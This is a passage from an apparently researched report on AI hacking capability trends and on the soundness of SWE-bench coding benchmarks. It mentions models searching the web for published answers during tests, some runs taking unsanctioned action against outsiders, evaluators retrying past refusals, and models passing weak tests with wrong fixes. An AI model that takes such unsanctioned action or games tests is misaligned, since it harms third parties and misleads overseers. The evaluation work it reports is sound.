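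Release dates also add some uncertainty. After its April evaluation, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that performed better than the first, so the same model name can refer to versions with different levels of ability. As of late October 2026, AISI had listed no later post devoted to the cyber trend.

### Peters's estimate and the Lyptus study

The Lyptus Research study grew out of a hobby project. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (July 2025), the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to hacking and paid for the tests himself. He estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling about every five months and had reached six minutes for the best models.

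Peters combined five sets of tasks, 552 in all. Two sets contained short command-writing exercises, most of which take an expert less than a minute. The other three came from hacking competitions for school pupils, university students and professionals. The first team to solve the hardest task took 25 hours. For the professional competitions, Peters measured human time by how long it took until the first team solved each task. For most of the others, he relied on estimates made with the help of an AI model. He wrote that he leaned heavily on this help for the longer and more complex tasks because he was not a security professional.

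Each model had one attempt per task, and on the competition tasks it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times. Random variation could therefore change the ranking of models, and Peters suspected that it had, because OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than its larger o3. He was also nearly certain that many of the tasks had been in the models' training data. He caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their network access.

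Later in 2025, Peters and Jack Payne set out how they would improve the study. They planned to:

- add tasks based on real vulnerabilities, because all the longer tasks in the first study came from competitions
- run each model three to five times on every task
- test more models, including some that Peters could not afford the first time
- pay a security expert to estimate how long the tasks take

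Ten security professionals took part. Peters says in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, a page on the grant site Manifund, that the grants for this work led to the formation of Lyptus Research as a non-profit. Lyptus has published its task data, so its results are easier to check than those of AISI, which withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

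According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026. Clark quotes the study as putting their horizon at 3.2 hours of expert work. That figure is for a limit of two million tokens, and GPT-5.3 Codex had a much longer horizon when Lyptus allowed it more tokens.

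Peters found a doubling time of five months for the whole period from 2019 to mid-2025. The comparable figure from Lyptus, the better study, is 9.8 months, almost twice as long. That is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 5.3 in Peters. Lyptus's other figure, 5.7 months, is close to Peters's five, but it doesn't confirm the earlier result because it covers a different period.

Much of this difference comes from the oldest models. Peters's trend doubles every five months, which makes about 13 doublings between the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and the best models of June 2025. Counting back from the 2025 horizon of six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of around a thirtieth of a second, far shorter than any task in his study. The Decoder's summary of the Lyptus results gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds. A lower starting point makes the trend steeper, and neither study can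 measure such a weak model well. The estimate for the years since 2024 is more useful because it doesn't depend on GPT-2.

The two studies also give different estimates of how capable recent models are. If the best horizon had grown from six minutes in June 2025 at Peters's rate, it would have been about 18 minutes in February 2026. Lyptus measured a horizon ten times as long. Models may have improved faster than Peters's trend, but the change of method probably accounts for part of the gap. Peters's limit of 25 tool calls would cut off many long attacks before they succeeded. He also suggested that the human completion times he used were too short, because they came from some of the world's best competition teams. If a task takes an ordinary professional two hours and such a team 30 minutes, using the team's time makes a model's horizon a quarter as long.

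### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. The delay between the best closed models and equally capable open-weight ones is therefore the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use the same hacking ability without restrictions.

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured this delay by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each open-weight model and comparing their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at the 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

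AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall. The upper end comes from its cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. Lyptus independently put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Lyptus also estimated that time horizons double every 5.7 months, which would mean the best open-weight model has roughly half the time horizon of the best closed one.

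AISI checked its matches by running all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. It made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI overcame the refusals by retrying a few times.

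The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro 28 cents. These costs are estimated from advertised prices, but they would let an attacker make many more attempts with V4-Pro than with Opus 4.5 for the same money.

A shorter lag does not necessarily mean open-weight models are catching up with the best closed ones. The method can measure the lag only for levels of ability that open-weight models have already reached. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February, but by the time it came out in June, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already far surpassed those models. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

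Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, was an early test of this. UK AISI and CAISI found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report a score on AISI's narrow suite.

Their main benchmark was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent starts with a known vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. It first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program. Later steps include reading and changing the program's memory, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

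Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the last and most serious step, so its score reflects progress through the earlier steps. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

The agencies also used The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range modelled on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. In AISI's April tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 was therefore about level on this range with a closed model released five months earlier, which fits AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The first version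 of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model, had not matched that result more than three months after Mythos Preview was announced.

This comparison is rough because it rests on one range and a few attempts. The agencies' overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is also less certain than their estimates for other models, because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

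### What the agreement between the series supports

The doubling times cover different periods and use different success rates, which partly explains why they differ. AISI calculated the one in the last row from METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview. Including it would shorten the doubling time to four months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | hacking | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months |
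| Lyptus Research | hacking | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 50% and 80% | since early 2023 | 8 months |
| Lyptus Research | hacking | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR's data, analysed by AISI | software | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The three doubling-time estimates that start in 2024 lie between 4.2 and 5.7 months. They use different tasks and completion times from different people, so a few badly chosen tasks are unlikely to have produced the growth. The agreement also makes it less likely that the growth comes mainly from models memorising published solutions. Memorisation could inflate results on public tasks, such as those Peters used, but AISI built its own tasks and its doubling time is slightly shorter than Lyptus's.

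The series are much less independent in other ways. They all use the best models from the same few developers, so one exceptional release would raise them all. They also all rely on human completion times, many of which are estimates. Suppose experts judge short tasks correctly but think the longest ones take twice as long as they really do. A measured rise from 15 minutes to eight hours, or five doublings, would then be a true rise from 15 minutes to four hours, or four doublings. A doubling time of 4.7 months would become 5.9 months. If AISI's and Lyptus's experts made the same mistake, their results would still agree.

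Success rates on fixed tasks avoid this problem because they don't use completion times. The rise in success rates on AISI's apprentice tasks and the first successes on its expert tasks are therefore separate evidence that models have improved greatly, though they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that compares AI agents with people, also concludes that models are now too capable for the simpler settings that evaluators used before. It recommends tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

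The evidence that models have improved rapidly since 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. Even the two recent hacking estimates lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, doubling every 5.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 19, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34.

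## How far can models get in simulated company networks and against real software?

By December 2026, two OpenAI models could take control of a simulated company network whose builders had planted no way in, although nobody was defending it. Eight months earlier, the first model to complete an attack on a much weaker simulated network did so in three of ten attempts.

Attacks on company networks are much longer than the tasks in AISI's narrow suite. An intruder usually has to explore the network, collect passwords and move from one machine to another before reaching anything valuable. AISI notes that an attack like this can involve dozens of steps and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Evaluators have therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. Irregular also tests models on real software.

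A model that is good at every step of a long attack can still fail to finish it. If a model completes each step with probability p and gets only one try at each, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. With a success rate of 95% per step, it would finish a 32-step attack only 19% of the time, compared with 72% of the time at 99% per step. A small gain in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of completed attacks. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents can often retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others.

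An attack chain also tests whether a model can use what it learned on one machine to attack another. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of cyber ranges, points out that earlier tests typically didn't require a model to find a way into a network and then take control of several machines inside it.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In AISI's first two ranges, experts arranged weaknesses in a fixed sequence, and the model starts as an attacker who has just gained access to the network. The Last Ones has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, which begin with reconnaissance and end with control of a whole company network. Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment.

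AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and the average number of steps completed. The average allows comparison between models that never finish. GPT-4o, from 2024, was among the oldest models tested. Its progress on The Last Ones levelled off early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. Those three attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not much better than Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from the three attempts that finished.

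That version could not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch reports that it did so in two of ten attempts, while AISI's May 2026 post reports three of ten. The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

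Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview precisely. If they were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance in almost one comparison in five. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer version is really better. All these figures come from attempts limited to 100 million tokens each, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

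#### Fourteen hours or twenty?

Published estimates of how long a person would need to complete The Last Ones differ. teiss' *chaos or control*, which describes an article that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 30 March 2026, gives 14 hours. AISI's April post on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours and doesn't mention the earlier figure. The range has 32 steps in both accounts, so AISI probably revised its estimate without lengthening the attack.

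The change equals about half a doubling, or a little over two months of progress if time horizons double every 4.7 months. It doesn't affect AISI's trend, because AISI excludes the ranges from its time horizons. But since both numbers are estimates, it shows how uncertain human times are for long attacks.

The two accounts also differ on Opus 4.6, which completed 22 of the 32 steps according to teiss but averaged 16 according to AISI. The higher number is probably the model's best attempt. It equals Mythos Preview's average, so a reader who compared the two would wrongly conclude that there had been no progress.

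#### An undefended network

Both ranges are easier than most real networks. They lack active defenders and common security tools, and they don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to.

The results in *AgentCyberRange* suggest that defenders would make a considerable difference. The agents completed a substantial share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied between runs and they often missed less visible ways in. They also left warning signs and triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to expose intruders, so a company monitoring its network might have stopped some of the successful attacks early.

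### Zero Energy

AISI had expected its undefended ranges to become too easy, and it built harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. It published results from the hardest of these on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which draws on AISI's technical report, describes a network divided into separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Each area has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft software many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and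 software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

The model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. Its goal is to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research area. In this case, the hash gives the attacker control of the area's Windows systems. AISI told the models only the goal. It ran the test without internet access, which prevents the sort of unsanctioned action against outsiders that AISI found in 10 of 122 other cyber test runs.

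The most important difference from The Last Ones is that Zero Energy has no planted route. When experts plant a series of weaknesses, they know a solution exists, and a model may benefit from having seen similar exercises in training. In Zero Energy, the model had to find a route the builders didn't know about. The NCSC had reviewed the design without finding a complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which takes this detail from another publication.

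GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur, who reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
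| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the typical run took almost three times as long. Several headlines, including Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gave only the fastest time.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true success rate of at least 74% on this range. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven, the lower limit is 72%. It's harder to judge how reliably Sol fails, because Mathur doesn't say how many attempts it made. If it failed all of three attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 71%. If it failed all of twelve, the upper limit would be 26%.

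The contrast between no successes and all successes may also exaggerate the difference in ability. A model that fails at the last obstacle gets the same result as one that fails at the first. Sol may have lacked only one skill that the attack required, or it may have been far from succeeding.

According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it to last "a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Models had not done this on AISI's earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a planted route requires less original research. The behaviour could therefore reflect the harder task as well as the better models.

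#### The router error and other limits

AISI had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but a mistake in the range's router configuration let them skip this stage. Help Net Security quotes AISI's explanation that a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network. This let it reach internal services and the servers that control Windows accounts directly from its starting machine. The models still had no passwords, but they effectively started inside the network.

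Because of this mistake, Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether models can break in from outside. The mistake affects the evidence about what they can do once inside much less, because they still had to defeat the protections on the internal systems. Real networks also contain unnoticed mistakes, so the error isn't entirely unrealistic. AISI plans to correct it and to test models starting both outside and inside the network.

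Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company:

- Automated protection was running on the machines, but neither people nor AI systems were monitoring the network or responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal login secrets, which is relevant when the goal is a password hash.
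- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.
- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not apply to the public versions of the models.

Other differences between Zero Energy and a real company do not clearly make it easier to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also has no real users, who can notice an attack but can also fall for a fraudulent email, and no old, neglected systems, which often give an attacker an easy way in. The goal is also narrow, and does not test whether a model can find the valuable research, copy it out of the network and remain unnoticed, as a real intruder might have to.

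AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable as a statement about the models' abilities, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could improve the results. But the success rate against real companies could be much lower than on Zero Energy if defenders were present and every protection was on.

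### Irregular's tests on real software

A simulated network is only as realistic as its builders make it. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite avoids this problem by using real products. Some of its challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, while others let it exploit a known one in a realistic setup.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The table gives Irregular's success rates for all three of its suites.

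| Suite and category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, though the differences between its scores (14%, 15% and 17%) are too small to suggest that the Hard challenges were easier. GPT-6 Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the others, but it also scored higher on Hard than on Medium.

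Irregular had to predict the difficulty of each challenge, which is hard to do when nobody has planted a vulnerability, because the effort required depends on a flaw that may still be undiscovered. The difficulty labels are therefore a poor scale of ability below Elite, and GPT-6 Astra's 39% on Hard challenges doesn't show that it can do 39% of what human experts find hard. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the labels, since both models faced the same challenges.

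The Elite result comes from few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol's 34 successes imply that at least 194 challenges were Easy, Medium or Hard, which leaves about 30 at most for Elite. Failing all of them is still evidence of a limit, but a model that could solve one Elite challenge in ten would occasionally fail them all too.

#### New vulnerabilities

FrontierCyber can also produce evidence besides scores. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's makers do not yet know about, and Irregular is reporting them to the organisations concerned. One was in what was then the latest version of a widely used open-source database. The flaw could let an attacker who can reach the database over a network run commands on the server.

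Another vulnerability was in the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would need a second vulnerability to get past the sandbox. The model also found that, on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission only to read text messages could change or delete them.

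These results required more of the model than those on ExploitBench, where the agent starts with a known vulnerability. They are also strong evidence that the model doesn't only repeat published solutions, because none had been published for flaws that were still unknown. But Irregular describes only a few cases and withholds the technical details, so outsiders can't yet check how difficult the flaws were to find.

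#### Better attacks, no better evasion

In the ten long scenarios of CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was more than double Sol's, and it solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Progress on the Atomic Challenges was uneven. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in two of the three categories, where Sol was already close to the maximum, but the two models were almost equal in the third, evasion.

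GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. The two it never solved must be evasion challenges, since it succeeded in every attempt at the other kinds. With so few challenges, an improvement in evasion could have gone unnoticed. Still, evasion was the only skill that showed no improvement, and it is especially important against a company with active defenders. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy penalises a model for lacking it.

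Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model compromised a hardened network in every completed run. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened". AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, had stronger controls than The Last Ones, but AISI had turned some protections off and the router contained a mistake. A network also gives an attacker more opportunities than a single well-protected product, because the attacker can combine many components.

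Tests by the security firm XBOW support this distinction between a product and the system around it. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 in them, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Yet losing access to the running system reduced performance more than losing the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. XBOW explained that many vulnerabilities come from how a system is configured or how individually secure parts interact.

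In a case from AISI, a model searching a real cloud system found a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data in five steps. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### What each kind of target adds

The Last Ones is the most useful of these tests for comparing models of very different ability, because its builders know the attack route and can count the steps each model completes. Failures are also easy to interpret, since a solution is known to exist. But a high score on such a range may partly reflect skill at finding the kinds of flaw that test builders like to plant.

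Zero Energy rules out that explanation for success, but failures on such a range are harder to interpret. If only Sol had attempted it, nobody could have known whether the model was too weak or the network had no route through. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed, which made Sol's failure evidence about Sol's ability.

FrontierCyber provides the best evidence that models can find flaws outside artificial environments. It provides less evidence about intrusions, because taking over a database server or one part of a browser is only a stage in an attack on a company. The cloud case is evidence of both, because the model found a whole chain in a real system, but it is a single example. Together, the tests provide strong evidence that models can find and combine weaknesses without human help, but little evidence that they can do so unnoticed.

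### The NCSC's reading of Zero Energy

The NCSC responded to AISI's results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he added that they were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

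Haigh did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. This is a much weaker claim than saying they could compromise any network. He based it on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees as well as on the test, and he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. If so, the missing defenders matter less for his conclusion, since many companies have no capable team watching their networks either.

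According to Diario TI, Haigh also said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, an attack like the one on Zero Energy that began at six on a Friday evening would have an even chance of being over by half past nine on Saturday morning, and a company that checks its alerts only during office hours would not find out until Monday.

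Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, remove unnecessary connections to the internet and install security updates within hours. Help Net Security quotes his forecast that open-weight models will probably have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so that lag implies a date between January and March 2027. The forecast assumes that open-weight developers can match the latest jump as quickly as they matched earlier progress, but AISI's July study did not settle whether they can.

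## What do tests built from real code repositories show, and how sound are they?

On tests built from real software projects, the best models fixed about 2% of reported problems in 2023 and about 95% in 2026. However, these two scores come from different sets of tasks, and auditors have found that many of the tasks reject correct solutions, accept wrong ones or have answers that models saw in training.

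### From a bug report to a task

Most of these tests follow the method that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *SWE-bench*. *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users report faults in issues, and developers propose fixes in pull requests, which often add tests for the change. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

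One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose rule for valid usernames accepted names ending in a line break. The developer's fix replaced the symbol at the end of the rule's search pattern with a stricter one. In the task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the fix, but not the fix or the tests.

As in the calendar library example, the agent must pass two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fixed version. In the Django case, such a test could use a username that ends in a line break. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and cover features that already worked.

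Benchmark builders who draw on real repositories get thousands of realistic tasks without having to write them. But the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and the benchmark uses those tests to judge any fix a model produces. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wrong solutions that pass to this mismatch. The mismatch also explains why some correct solutions fail.

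### The rise in scores

Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose which files Claude 2 could see, so the model did not explore the code as an agent would. It solved 4.8% when given the files that the developers had edited.

OpenAI suspected that many of SWE-bench's tasks were unfair. In one, the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers examined 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers checking each one. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the remaining tasks as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

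OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks with the best open-source scaffold, about twice its 16% score on the full set. This is partly because the Verified tasks are easier. The developers thought that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the full set had made models look worse than they were.

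On the full set, GPT-4o scored 16%, about eight times Claude 2's 1.96%, and the best agents on the public leaderboard had reached 20% by then. Comparing Claude 2's 1.96% with the 33.2% scored on a subset makes the increase look seventeenfold. Some of the eightfold difference comes from better scaffolds. On SWE-bench Lite, another subset, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one, according to OpenAI.

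The later scores all come from the Verified subset. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June 2026 and reports that the evaluator vals.ai got the same result in its own test.

| Date | Tasks | Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | full set | Claude 2 | 1.96% | SWE-bench's authors |
| August 2024 | full set | GPT-4o | 16% | reported by OpenAI |
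| August 2024 | Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| end of 2025 | Verified | Doubao-Seed-Code with the TRAE scaffold | 78.8% | entry on the public leaderboard |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | vals.ai |

Even a score of 95% reflects success on fairly small repairs. In the sample used in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the developers' own fixes changed about 17 lines on average. As the title implies, a project's maintainers may still reject a solution that passes the tests.

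### Correct solutions that fail

Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. One issue was a request for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who made the change wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import the function by that name. That name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that calls its function anything else fails the task, even if its diagrams are correct.

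Tests can also check for work that nobody asked the agent to do. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three separate faults in the same function. The Verified task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

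Faults like these make scores too low, and they matter more as models improve. A few unfair tasks make little difference when a model solves 2% of the test, but they can make up much of what is left unsolved when it solves 80%.

### Wrong solutions that pass

Another Django task is to change how the framework passes a database password to a separate program. The function that starts that program accepts only text, so the developer's fix converts the password to text first. The hidden test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 solutions that left out the conversion and still passed. These solutions would fail if a user had entered the password as a number.

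A faulty solution can also pass because SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified run only the test files that the original developer changed, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). An agent can therefore break a feature whose tests are in another file without losing credit.

Yu and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, collected 11,041 passing solutions by the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard to find out how often wrong solutions pass. They used GPT-5 to write additional tests in two stages. First, it wrote tests for code around the fix that the original tests never ran. Then it wrote deliberately faulty fixes and, whenever one passed, added a test to catch it.

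The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the solutions, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent down to fifth place. The weak tests had therefore inflated scores and distorted the ranking.

Tests written by a model can be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that those for 53 tasks required details of the developer's own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the rejected share of 19.8%. Without any new tests for those 53 tasks, the share falls to 15.2%, so the finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

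Earlier studies found fewer wrong solutions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the passing solutions were wrong. UTBoost, an older set of additional tests, rejected only about 1% of the 11,041 solutions that Yu and colleagues collected. These figures are probably lower because the searches were less thorough, and faults that appear only with unusual input are easy to miss. But some of the faults in the higher figure may be too rare to matter much to users. A reasonable estimate is that 8% to 20% of the passing solutions on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 were wrong.

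### Solutions that the model already knows

SWE-bench's projects and their developers' fixes are public, so models can be trained on both. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question three models about each Verified task: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out what each model had memorised.

All three models could reproduce the developer's fix or specific details of the issue for some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new search pattern and the exact lines to change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix.

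Memory is especially helpful when a test is too strict, because a model that remembers the project's history can pass where an equally good programmer without that knowledge would fail. One Django task requires a setting called edit_only, which the issue doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced a setting with that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

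OpenAI's questioning is strong evidence that models have seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raises their scores. A model may solve a task without using what it remembers, and it may have learned something useful from a fix that it can't recite.

An agent can also find the answer during the test. A code repository normally contains a record of every change, so restoring an old version may leave the later fix in the record. To prevent this in its own runs, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and gives the agent no network access (*SWE-bench Verified*). These measures don't help if the issue itself contains the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a manual analysis of 251 solutions by an early GPT-4 agent on the original SWE-bench, also summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?*. The issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of the cases, including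 one from SymPy.

### Why 59.4% is not the share of faulty Verified tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for work missing from the task description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other faults.

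The 138 audited tasks were those that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests should be concentrated among these tasks, because an unfair test makes a model fail. The 59.4% fault rate therefore can't be extended to all 500 tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set.

The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those tasks consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. But they could easily have tests that accept wrong solutions, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that many do. Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

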